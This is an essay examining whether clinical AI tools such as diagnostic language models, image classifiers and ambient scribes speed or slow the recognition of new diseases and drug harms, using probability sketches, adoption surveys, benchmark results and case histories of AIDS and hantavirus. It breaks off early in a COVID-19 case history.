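# Clinical AI and the discovery of new diseases and drug harms

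## How new diseases and drug harms come to be known

Many diseases and drug harms first became known because somebody noticed an unusual patient. *Outlier analysis for accelerating clinical discovery* (Janoudi, Uzun and colleagues, 2024) gives examples that include Kawasaki disease (an inflammation of the blood vessels, mostly in young children), hantavirus pulmonary syndrome (a severe lung infection caught from rodents) and the muscle breakdown that statins, the common cholesterol drugs, occasionally cause. Clinicians made these known through case reports, which are short published accounts of one or a few patients. AIDS came to light in much the same way, as did the limb malformations in newborns caused by thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness.

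Here, an anomaly is a patient, finding or group of cases that current medical knowledge does not explain well. Some anomalies turn out to be new diseases and others adverse drug reactions, which are harmful and unintended effects of medicines. The profession of pharmacovigilance works to detect, assess and prevent these reactions, mainly after a drug has reached the market.

Clinicians now have AI available for much of their observing and writing. A tool that proposes a diagnosis in seconds may lead them to accept a familiar explanation for an odd case before anyone has wondered about it, and if most clinicians consult the same few tools, they may all accept the same explanation. Software might also pick out an odd case that a tired doctor would have missed, and find others like it in a million records. No study appears to have directly measured the feared loss of discoveries, so any judgment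 about which effect is likely to prevail, and under what conditions, has to rest on evidence about parts of the process.

### From one odd case to an established finding

That process has five steps:

1. Someone notices an anomaly.
2. That person judges it worth pursuing.
3. They record it, or report it to somebody else.
4. Others combine it with similar cases.
5. Studies test the suspicion.

Someone other than a doctor can take the first step. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke recalls in the James Lind Library, an online history of how people have tested treatments, that a mother first suggested the link between her daughter's rare vaginal tumour and diethylstilboestrol, a drug the mother had taken in pregnancy two decades earlier.

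The second step is harder than it sounds, because most odd findings are not new. Janoudi and colleagues sort the causes of an outlier (an observation that departs from the expected) into errors, such as an extra digit typed into a patient's weight; faults, which in medicine usually means a known disease; natural variation, such as extreme height in a healthy person; and novelty, meaning a mechanism that nobody has accounted for. These can look alike at the bedside, and clinicians don't have time to investigate every odd finding, though they have to investigate some to discover anything new.

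At the third step, the doctor records or reports the observation. They may write it in the patient's notes, publish a case report, or send a spontaneous report, which is a report of a suspected drug harm that a clinician, patient or company sends outside a study. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, one of several systems set up after the thalidomide disaster, collects such reports. Clinicians report only a small share of the harms they see. Janoudi and colleagues attribute this to competing demands on clinicians' time and doubt about whether a journal would want the case.

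Combining cases matters because some anomalies are visible only across several patients. Six cases of a rare infection in the same town in a month are surprising, even though a single case would not be. In drug safety, this fourth step produces a signal, which is information suggesting a new or newly understood link between a medicine and a harm that deserves investigation. The link may still be false. Only at the fifth step do researchers compare people who took the drug with people who did not, or look for the microbe in patients and in healthy controls, and they drop a fair number of suspicions as a result.

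### Why drug trials miss rare harms

Much depends on chance observation, even though regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale, because trials are usually too small to rule out rare harms. Suppose that 3,000 people take a new drug in a trial and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally take the highest risk still reasonably compatible with this result to be the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, that value is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. For 3,000 patients it gives 3/3,000, so the true rate of liver failure could still be about 1 in 1,000.

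If a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, the chance that the harm appears at least once among the 3,000 is 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a company would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people. A single case would be weak evidence against the drug, because people fall ill for many reasons during a trial, and the chance of seeing two or more is only about 4%. Harms that are common anyway, such as heart attacks, are even harder to detect. If 30 of the 3,000 would have had a heart attack without the drug, the drug adds an average of 0.3 cases to those 30.

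Trials are limited by whom they include and how long they last, as well as by their size. Janoudi and colleagues point out that pregnant women are among the people drug research most often excludes. Trials also usually end far too early to detect harms that take two decades to appear.

If a million people take a drug once it is on sale, a harm of 1 in 10,000 will affect about 100 of them. If each prescriber has 50 patients on the drug, there are 20,000 prescribers, and almost all of those who see the harm will see it only once. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of them notice something odd, half of those think it worth pursuing, and one in five of those sends a report. Five reports then reach the people who combine them. If only a quarter notice, two or three reports arrive, which may be too few to stand out. Later steps cannot recover a case that nobody noticed or wrote down, although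 a search of medical records can sometimes recover one that nobody reported.

### The tools, and where they enter

Three kinds of clinical AI matter most here, and they touch the process at different points.

Image classifiers sort pictures into categories learned from images that experts have labelled. They can mark a suspicious shadow on a mammogram or a growth in the bowel during a colonoscopy. They affect noticing, the first step in discovery, and they work for the things they are built to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme. Compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading by 44%. Fewer human readings give people fewer chances to see an anomaly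 that no category covers, but radiologists could spend the hours saved on puzzling cases. The trial did not examine either effect.

Language models that suggest diagnoses take a description of the patient in words and return possible explanations, often with references. They can affect whether a doctor notices an unusual case, and even more whether the doctor keeps wondering about it, because a plausible named diagnosis is a reason to stop. If the doctor asks the model whether anyone has described such a case before, the answer can also be a reason to continue. The model can then help draft the report.

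Ambient scribes listen to the consultation and write the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check. They belong to the third step but also affect the fourth, because anyone who later searches medical records for similar cases can find only what the notes contain. If a patient mentions a strange taste in the mouth and the scribe leaves it out as irrelevant, the detail is lost unless the clinician adds it back.

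### How many clinicians use them

Physicians' use of AI has grown fast, though the figures depend a good deal on what surveys count. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 72% of US physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% is higher because it covers "awareness or use". Much of this use has little to do with diagnosis. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. AI was used by 28% to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, the category closest to scribes, and by 17% for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

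Later surveys point to heavier use. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November on a poll by the doctors' network Doximity, which found that more than half of US physicians now use AI every day. They increasingly use it for clinical questions as well as paperwork. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses use AI daily, and that 38% of doctors use it several times a day, up from 10% a year earlier. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical software, so its results call for some caution, but its figure for doctors' daily use is close to Doximity's.

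Records of actual use are better evidence than polls, and they exist for OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians type medical questions and get answers drawn from the literature. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a study published in *JAMA* in October and summarised in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinicians in the study sent 270 million queries in that time, of which 13.9%, or more than 37 million, were about diagnosis. They also often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where they most need help and are least able to tell whether a case is new to medicine or just new to them.

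The use of clinical AI is likely to keep growing, partly because missed diagnoses do so much harm. Sánchez cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients in the United States each year, and that about 795,000 people there die or are permanently disabled by such errors. Screening programmes will also find it hard to refuse tools that demonstrably find more cancers with less labour. Demand for care and its cost are both rising, which *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) gives as a reason for Microsoft's work on diagnosis. Doctors expect to use more diagnostic AI. In the American Medical Association survey, 45% of those who thought it relevant to their practice already used it or expected to by the end of 2026. Clinicians also took up OpenEvidence without the government pressure needed to spread electronic health records.

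### A system that beats doctors on hard cases

Accuracy is the other reason. The best-known recent result comes from a study that Microsoft AI published in *Science* on October 22 and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The physicians worked alone, and the study did not include specialist teams, who would normally see the hardest of these patients.

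An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must then ask questions and order tests. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. Once the doctor or AI commits to a diagnosis, a third model compares it with the published one and scores it out of five, with four or more counted as correct. MAI-DxO is a single language model that simulates a panel of five doctors, one of whom keeps the list of hypotheses while another challenges it. Most of its accuracy comes from the underlying model. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% by itself in the 2025 tests, and the panel raised that to 85.5% at its most accurate setting.

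This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam, and the gap between system and physicians is large. But it is limited as a test of discovering new diseases, because clinicians had already diagnosed every case before it appeared in the journal. A contestant who concluded that the illness matched nothing in the literature would be wrong in all 304 cases. The gatekeeper also has access to the diagnosis, and when someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, it makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case. Those made-up results are unlikely to include a stray finding that contradicts the accepted explanation, which is often the first sign of an anomaly.

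Skill at recognising known diseases could still plausibly help discovery. Many of the cases that puzzle generalists are rare but known diseases. If software reliably recognises those, fewer cases will remain unexplained, and those that do will be more likely to involve something new. This depends on the system leaving new conditions unexplained rather than giving them familiar diagnoses, and a benchmark made of solved cases cannot show whether it does.

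Other tests from 2026 have similar gaps. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model outperformed doctors on real patients but worked from text alone, without the images, sounds and nonverbal cues that clinicians take in. The thalidomide malformations were striking mainly in how they looked. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Harvard researchers found language models good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at drawing up the differential, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. That weakness may matter more for recognising anomalies than accuracy on the final diagnosis does, because one way to tell that a case is new is to go through a good differential and find that nothing on it fits.

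### Noticing, writing down, reporting

AI could change how often people notice anomalies, how they write them down, and whether they report them, and it could improve some of these while worsening others. Suppose a woman starts a new migraine drug and develops numb patches on her hands. Her doctor describes the numbness to a language model, which suggests carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at the wrist. If the doctor accepts this, nobody notices an anomaly. If the model instead points out that the pattern is wrong for a trapped nerve and asks about recent medicines, the doctor notices an anomaly they might otherwise have missed.

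Even if the doctor does notice, the scribe's draft may still read "hand numbness, likely carpal tunnel", with no mention of the drug or of when the patches appeared. A researcher who reviews the records a year later will then count the case as a trapped nerve. A scribe that records the patient's own words, including dates, might leave a fuller note than the doctor would have typed. However complete the note is, someone still has to report the suspicion to the regulator or the manufacturer. Software that fills in the form could help a great deal with this, even if it did nothing to help doctors notice harms.

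Researchers need different methods to study these effects. They can compare a scribe's note with a recording of the consultation, and count spontaneous reports before and after a hospital adopts a tool. Noticing is the hardest to measure, because a doctor who never wonders about a patient's numb patches leaves no record of that. A fall in reports after AI arrives could therefore mean that clinicians notice less, or that they notice as much as before but trust the software to report what they see.

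## The theoretical case that shared diagnostic tools reduce discovery

The worry about AI rests mostly on argument, because nobody can easily count the anomalies that clinicians fail to notice. Two law professors and a computer scientist set out the fullest version in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019), a paper about malpractice law rather than discovery. They concluded that once a machine diagnosed better than doctors, lawsuits and budgets would push doctors out of diagnosis, and medicine might then have no way of finding out where the machine was wrong.

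### How better diagnosis could close the loop

Froomkin and colleagues start by supposing that a machine makes fewer errors than the average physician in some specialty, by a statistically significant margin. They have in mind fields such as radiology and pathology, where diagnosis happens away from the bedside and another doctor still sees the patient.

In the United States, doctors commit malpractice when they injure a patient through care below the standard of a reasonably competent physician. New technology can raise that standard quickly. Courts expected doctors to X-ray suspected fractures very soon after X-rays became available. Doctors could once defend themselves by showing they had followed the custom of their profession, but by 2009 almost half of the states had replaced that test with ordinary reasonable care. A hospital that did without a demonstrably better machine would therefore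 risk losing a lawsuit whenever its doctors missed something. It would also have little excuse, because it could send its scans to a computer elsewhere without installing new equipment.

At first the hospital pays for the machine and for the doctors who check it. To save money, the hospital then gives fewer doctors more cases each, until they do little more than scan for absurd results. Doctors who overrule the machine take a legal risk, since it has the better record. Once the machine does as well alone as with a doctor, using it alone meets the legal standard. Students stop choosing the specialty, and there are few experts to label new images for later versions of the machine.

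By then, most new cases in the databases carry diagnoses that the machine made. Suppose it consistently reads scans of a new lung disease as sarcoidosis, a known inflammatory condition. Each scan enters the database under that label, and the next version, trained on those records, becomes more likely to repeat the error. Froomkin and colleagues ask where the data for a different diagnosis would come from: "If the answer is 'nowhere' then we have a problem." They call this a diagnostic monoculture, in which a specialty relies on one mechanized approach to diagnosis.

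They expect the problem to be worse if the machine also chooses the treatment. Doctors who disagree treat similar patients differently, which produces unplanned comparisons between treatments. A machine that always recommends the same drugs for a type of cancer produces no data on how those patients would do with radiation.

Froomkin and colleagues argue that nobody could be confident that a machine retrained on its own results would stay good or keep improving, but they don't claim that it must get worse. They concede that doctors also repeat one another's errors, though doctors can criticise each other. They mention new diseases only briefly, saying that any legal remedy should leave medicine able to respond to them.

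For discovery, the weakest point in the argument is the word "nowhere". Patients with a wrong diagnosis often come back. Their treatment fails, or they die and a pathologist examines the tissue, and these facts can enter the record even if nobody doubted the diagnosis. The loop is closed to this evidence only where outcomes are slow or ambiguous, or where nobody connects them to the original scan. Doctors would probably notice a new disease that killed people within a week, but they might not notice one that caused ten years of mild fatigue. The legal part of the argument is also still a forecast. The clinical reference service epocrates, summarizing a 2026 *JAMA* article on autonomous AI, notes that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human.

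### Diseases missing from the records

A similar loop can arise without lawsuits or a loss of specialists. *Diagnostic scope* (Weissman, Zwaan and Bell, 2024) defines a clinical setting's diagnostic scope as the range of diagnoses in it. The true scope contains every diagnosis possible there. The considered scope contains those that clinicians and patients think of, and the recorded scope ("observed" in the paper) contains those that clinicians write down, correctly or not.

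These scopes can differ a great deal. In some parts of the world, parasitic infection causes nearly a quarter of cases of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Most American doctors would not consider this cause, so it may be absent from American records and from any tool that learns from them. A traveller who develops parasitic pancreatitis in Ohio has a disease that is within the true scope but perhaps outside the other two.

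Clinicians everywhere first record every new disease under other names, such as pneumonia or stress, and a tool trained on their records learns to use those names too. Some clinicians will then accept the tool's suggestion without looking hard for evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias, and will record more cases under the wrong name. Weissman and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, in which a tool trained beforehand would miss the new disease. Even after developers retrained it on records from the first months, it could keep missing cases in the same way that doctors had early on.

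This loop depends on wrong labels, so ten different tools would all have the problem if they learned from the same records. It applies most directly to software that chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses, which is the kind Weissman and colleagues mainly discuss, whereas a language model can at least write that nothing fits.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, ran an extreme version of the loop. They trained a language model on 216,307 radiology reports and had it write new ones. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the machine-written reports alone, and repeated this for four generations. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports, while common findings such as pneumonia survived. In a second experiment,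 each generation was trained on real chest X-rays paired only with its predecessor's reports. The share of reports that read "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13% to 40%.

This is unlikely to happen as fast in hospitals, where records mix human and machine text and clinicians correct at least some of the drafts. The models in the experiment were also small, and adding real reports to each round of training reduced the damage. The experiment is good evidence that rare findings are among the first to disappear, though it is a poor guide to how quickly that would happen in practice. It also tested known findings, which have names. A new disease would be visible only in unusual descriptions, which may be even easier to lose.

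### Twenty patients with a new disease

Even if a shared tool has learned nothing wrong, it could also make discovery less likely by reducing the number of independent chances to notice an anomaly. Suppose that 20 people fall ill with a new disease, each sees a different clinician, and each clinician independently has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting the anomaly. The chance of no reports is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one is about 88%. One report may not persuade anybody, so the chance of three or more also matters. It is about 32%, because the chances of exactly zero, one and two reports are about 12%, 27% and 29%.

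Now suppose the clinicians use AI that offers a plausible familiar diagnosis, and that this halves their chance of noticing to 0.05. The chance of at least one report falls to 64%. The chance of at least three falls by a much larger proportion, to 7.5%, because several clinicians must notice.

If everyone instead relies on one system that has a 50% chance of flagging all 20 patients and otherwise flags none, the chance of at least one report and the chance of at least three are both 50%. That is worse than the unaided clinicians for getting a first report and better for getting three. But this assumption favours the system, which flags ten patients on average while the clinicians flag two. If the system had a 10% chance of flagging all 20, so that it also flagged two on average, both chances would be only 10%. To match the unaided clinicians, the system would need an 88% chance of recognising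 the disease if one report is enough, and a 32% chance if three are needed.

The difference grows as the disease spreads. With 100 patients, clinicians who notice each case with probability 0.05 have a 99% chance of producing at least one report and an 88% chance of producing at least three. With the shared system, the chance is still 50%. Reduced alertness therefore mostly delays discovery, whereas a shared blind spot can prevent it until somebody changes the system or stops relying on it.

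These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Each patient sees one clinician, once.
- Everyone who notices the anomaly reports it.
- Somebody collects the reports and sees that they belong together.
- False alarms cost nothing. (If that were really true, the best system would be one that flagged every patient in the country.)

The example also treats clinicians as either fully independent or fully alike, and real ones are neither. Suppose that half of new diseases are conspicuous and half are obscure, and that each clinician notices a conspicuous disease with probability 0.19 and an obscure one with probability 0.01. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one report falls from 88% to 58%, because all 20 clinicians usually miss an obscure disease. The chance of at least three reports rises slightly, to 38%.

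Clinicians who use the shared system might also keep looking on their own. If each still notices with probability 0.05, whether or not the system flags the patient, the chances are 82% and 54%. Even inattentive clinicians add a lot, provided they don't miss the same cases as the system.

| Who notices | At least one report | At least three reports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent clinicians, probability 0.1 | 88% | 32% |
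| Independent clinicians, probability 0.05 | 64% | 7.5% |
| One shared system, all or none, probability 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Partly correlated clinicians, average probability 0.1 | 58% | 38% |
| Shared system plus independent clinicians at 0.05 | 82% | 54% |

### How far errors coincide

Froomkin and colleagues thought that competing providers with different algorithms should prevent a monoculture, but doubted that the market would support enough of them. Many language models are now available, but their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different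 companies.

Those were general exam questions, and the models tested are now old, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about diagnosis today. The trend with accuracy is more worrying, since hospitals will want the most accurate models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that explains why nobody may resist this. A shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier independent judgments would, because its failures coincide. A hospital that buys the best tool helps its own patients, and has no reason to consider that doing so removes an independent observer.

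However, the threshold for too much agreement is partly the analyst's choice. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear when the analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. Some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others, so two doctors who had never met would also often choose the same one. Models can also differ in their values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found no evidence that models' value priorities in clinical decisions were more alike than physicians', but a patient's care still involves only the one model that the clinic uses.

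Whether a model and a doctor fail on the same patients matters more for discovery. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors were more like other models' errors than like physicians'. On that evidence, a doctor is a better check on a model than a second model. But the doctor is an imperfect check, because some cases are hard for both. In breast screening, for example, AI also struggles with the lesions that radiologists find difficult.

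Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which the errors of clinicians and a model partly overlap. Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. If both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, they fail together about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. Averages like these may understate the problem for new diseases, which are likely to be among the hard cases.

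Clinician and model can also lose their independence when they work together. In 58 sampled cases from one trial, the model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

### Why shared tools might help instead

Doctors have never been fully independent observers, though much of the argument so far treats them that way when comparing them with AI. They learn from similar textbooks and follow the same guidelines. Froomkin and colleagues describe how American courts moved from local to national standards of care partly because medical training had become so uniform. They also cite research showing that "premature closure", or settling for the first conclusion, is a major cause of diagnostic error, so doctors already stop looking too soon without AI. Doctors also share specific blind spots. Weissman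 and colleagues note that they misdiagnose acute coronary syndromes, which include heart attacks, much more often in women than in men.

This is a strong objection. If doctors already tend to mistake a new disease for the same familiar one, the partly correlated clinicians in the example are a fairer baseline than the independent ones, and a shared tool would remove less variation between doctors' diagnoses. Weissman and colleagues also expect that a properly trained tool could fill gaps in clinicians' knowledge and correct some of their biases. For instance, it might prompt a doctor to ask about travel or a new medicine, and so reveal the detail that doesn't fit the familiar diagnosis.

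A tool that diagnoses known diseases well may also make new ones easier to find. Suppose a region has 1,000 unexplained cases, of which 990 are rare but known diseases and 10 are the same new disease. A specialist who picks a case at random has a 1 in 100 chance of picking a new one. If software correctly diagnoses 90% of the known diseases and leaves the new ones unexplained, 109 cases remain and about 1 in 11 is new. But if it also mislabels nine of the ten new cases as known diseases, 100 remain and only one is new. The specialist's chance is then 1 in 100 again, and nine of the ten patients who could have shown a pattern are no longer counted as unexplained.

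A shared tool is also easier to correct than a profession. Once someone has described a new disease, developers can add it for every user at once, and may be able to search old records for missed cases. That would help greatly with later reports of the disease, but a person or a system still has to produce the first report.

In August 2026, *JAMA* published the boldest opposition, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (since reposted by the investment firm Khosla Ventures), by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors with or without AI, but limit the claim to five mental tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that doctors who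 stay involved to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) relies mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where people alone did better than AI, but worsened them where AI alone did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The article gives two explanations. People, especially experts, distrust algorithms even after hearing that they are more accurate. Doctors may also lose skills that they leave to a machine, which researchers call deskilling.

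The paper acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that physicians still match or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some that used cases with atypical features. Two of its authors also have a financial stake in the outcome: Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, rejected the paper's conclusion in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that physicians "have to be in the loop". But he was stating a principle, and the meta-analysis is a better guide to accuracy on familiar tasks.

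Froomkin and colleagues expected doctors to leave diagnosis once they no longer improved on the machine, and the *JAMA* article, if it is right, makes that forecast more plausible. But the case for removing the doctor holds only for tasks at which AI alone is better, and nobody has shown which of the two is better at recognising a disease that has no name. It is hard to find out from accuracy studies that use solved cases, as Microsoft's did. Suppose a doctor overrules the machine ten times, is wrong nine times, and is right the tenth time because the patient has something new. Such a study would count the nine errors, and would probably either exclude the tenth patient or mark the doctor wrong again. Its results could justify leaving diagnosis to the machine for the sake of today's patients, without showing how that would harm the next people to catch the new disease.

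## Case histories of newly recognised diseases

AIDS, hantavirus pulmonary syndrome and COVID-19 had no names when doctors first noticed them, and enough of the people involved described what happened that readers can follow each discovery almost step by step. No diagnostic AI was used in the first reports. The answers given here are guesses at what a tool with only the medical knowledge of the time would probably have produced, based on what doctors believed and textbooks taught.

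### AIDS: the right diagnosis in the wrong patient

Early in 1981 Michael Gottlieb, a new assistant professor of immunology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked a junior colleague to look for interesting patients for teaching. According to the University of Rochester's *Michael Gottlieb*, the colleague brought him a 31-year-old man who had been healthy until a few weeks before. The man had lost a lot of weight and had a persistent fever, and thrush, a yeast infection, coated his mouth and gullet. A week after his first visit to the emergency room, he returned with Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that doctors knew from patients whose immune systems had failed.

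*Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), from the US Centers for Disease Control, was the first published account of AIDS. It describes five men aged 29 to 36 at three Los Angeles hospitals, and doctors had confirmed the infection in each of them with a sample of lung tissue. The cases were unexpected because the infection occurred in the United States almost only in people with severely weakened immunity, and four of the five men had no illness or treatment that would explain such weakness. The fifth had had Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, three years earlier. That might have passed for an explanation if he had been the only patient, but the autopsy found no trace of the cancer.

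Gottlieb's group had identified four cases by April. Joel Weisman, a physician in a Los Angeles suburb, had similar patients, according to UCLA Health's *What we've learned about disease in the 40 years since the discovery*. The doctors wrote up the cases with Wayne Shandera, an epidemiologist whom the CDC had stationed in the county health department, and submitted the report to the CDC's weekly bulletin in early May. According to CDC's *First Report of AIDS* (2001), the bulletin's editors showed it to specialists in parasitic and sexually transmitted diseases before publishing it on 5 June, roughly five months after Gottlieb met his first patient. The first peer-reviewed article took another four months.

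The CDC already had a second clue. Pentamidine, a drug for Pneumocystis pneumonia, had no US licence, so doctors could get it only from the CDC, where a technician named Sandy Ford handled their requests. She had no formal medical training but kept careful records. Schultz and Bloch (2016) describe in *In Memoriam* how she noticed early in 1981 that requests were increasing and that the patients were adult men, whereas most had previously been children. One New York doctor asked for a second course because the first had failed, which had never happened before. Two weeks later another doctor told her about five men with both the pneumonia and Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer usually found in elderly men, and she told her supervisor.

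Ford noticed the change because she knew the usual pattern of requests. Curran and Jaffe (2011), in *AIDS*, explain that the CDC had reviewed its past pentamidine requests and found that nearly all the patients had cancer or another known cause of weak immunity. If every pharmacy had stocked the drug, the same orders would have been scattered across the country and nobody would have read them together. Ford's files were also incomplete. Two of the five Los Angeles men recovered from pneumonia on a common antibiotic combination, so they probably never appeared in her records.

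Gottlieb and the CDC recognised the anomaly before they knew its cause. Gottlieb at first thought that a drug or toxin might be responsible and that the damage might be reversible. The CDC's editors discussed cytomegalovirus, a common virus that all five men carried. In March 1983 the CDC used the pattern of cases to issue advice on prevention, which proved essentially correct. French researchers first described HIV two months later.

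In 1981, a diagnostic tool given the first man's symptoms and lung sample would probably have returned "Pneumocystis pneumonia", and an accuracy study would have counted that as correct. An image classifier would have given only that diagnosis. A language model trained on the journals of the time would very likely have added that such patients usually have an immune deficiency, and suggested looking for a hidden cancer. This is good advice, and it could have led a less curious doctor than Gottlieb to the anomaly. The man with a history of Hodgkin's disease is the more worrying case, because his cancer was the kind of cause the model would have suggested looking for.

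Software could also have helped or hindered Ford's work. A program that checked each request against the accepted uses of pentamidine would have approved them all, since every patient had Pneumocystis pneumonia. One that counted requests by age and underlying illness might have detected the change before she did.

### Hantavirus: deaths that no single record connected

On 14 May 1993 a 19-year-old Navajo man, a competitive runner, became so short of breath on a car journey through New Mexico that his family stopped to call for help. He died in the emergency department in Gallup, his lungs full of fluid. *Hantavirus Pulmonary Syndrome* (Van Hook, 2018) gives the fullest account of what followed. State law required the hospital to report unexplained deaths to the Office of the Medical Investigator. Its investigator in Gallup, Richard Malone, remembered a young woman who had died there in the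 same way a few weeks before. Patricia McFeeley, the pathologist who examined the woman, had found no cause and had told Malone that the case puzzled her.

Malone then went to ask the runner's family to allow an autopsy. They told him they had been on their way to the funeral of the young man's fiancée, who had died days earlier after the same short illness. Malone's office had no record of her death. She had died at a clinic on the Navajo reservation, which was under tribal law and did not have to report to the state, so even a perfect search of the state's files would have missed her death.

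Malone told the story to Bruce Tempest, the hospital's medical director, who recalled at least two informal consultations with other doctors about young patients who had died in much the same way. Tempest told the Los Angeles Times (*Doctors still trying to diagnose mysteries of hantavirus*, 2012) that he had thought at the time, "It just doesn't fit." He asked colleagues around the region about similar cases while Malone went through the coroner's records, and they soon found several more.

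The state health department learned of the deaths within three days. (Van Hook dates this to 17 May, while CDC's *Outbreak of Acute Illness* (1993) puts the first notice on 14 May.) The department wrote to clinicians in four states asking for similar cases, and on 28 May it asked the CDC for help. By 4 June, CDC scientists had tested patients' antibodies against 25 viruses and found that they reacted only to hantaviruses, a group carried by rodents. By 16 June, 33 days after the runner's death, they had found the same new virus in local deer mice.

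Here too, doctors and the authorities first suspected familiar diseases. Plague occurs in the region, and Infectious Disease News (2007) reports that the authorities requested autopsies on the couple because they suspected it. Jay Butler, who led the CDC's field team, recalled in CDC's *Of Mice and Men* (2018) that doctors had given the earliest patients the standard antibiotics for pneumonia, apparently without effect, and that extensive routine testing had found no cause. These negative results helped the investigators a great deal, because without them the deaths could have been recorded as plague or severe pneumonia.

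A clinical AI tool in 1993 would probably have suggested influenza when the runner first went to a clinic with fever and aching muscles, which would have been sensible. After his death, it would have listed plague, influenza and overwhelming bacterial infection. Ranking hantavirus low or leaving it out would have been reasonable. Zaki, Blau and colleagues (2014), in *CDC Grand Rounds*, note that no hantavirus was known to make people ill in the United States, and that the dangerous ones elsewhere damaged the kidneys and caused bleeding.

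Wide reading might have overcome this. When the outbreak reached television, a doctor called to say that it resembled an illness he had seen in Korea in the 1950s. Butler's notes from 28 May show that the CDC virologist C. J. Peters had compared the pattern of cases to rodent-borne hantavirus, but Butler forgot the remark and did not think about hantaviruses for another week. A language model trained on the military medicine of the Korean War could well have made the same suggestion, and would have repeated it to anyone who asked. But the laboratory found the answer in only a week, so the gain would have been small. Connecting the deaths was harder, and the model could have helped with that only if somebody had described all of them to it together.

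### COVID-19: scanning a man who was not ill

On 26 December 2019 an elderly couple with fever and cough went to see Zhang Jixian, head of respiratory medicine at a Wuhan hospital. She thought their CT scans looked different from those of the usual viral pneumonias. She had investigated suspected cases of SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, when it reached the city in 2003. Li, Cui and Zhang (2020), in *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan*, say that experience made her alert to signs of an epidemic. She insisted on also scanning the couple's son. He had no symptoms of pneumonia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19's first weeks in Wuhan* (2021), but his lungs had the same hazy patches as his parents'.

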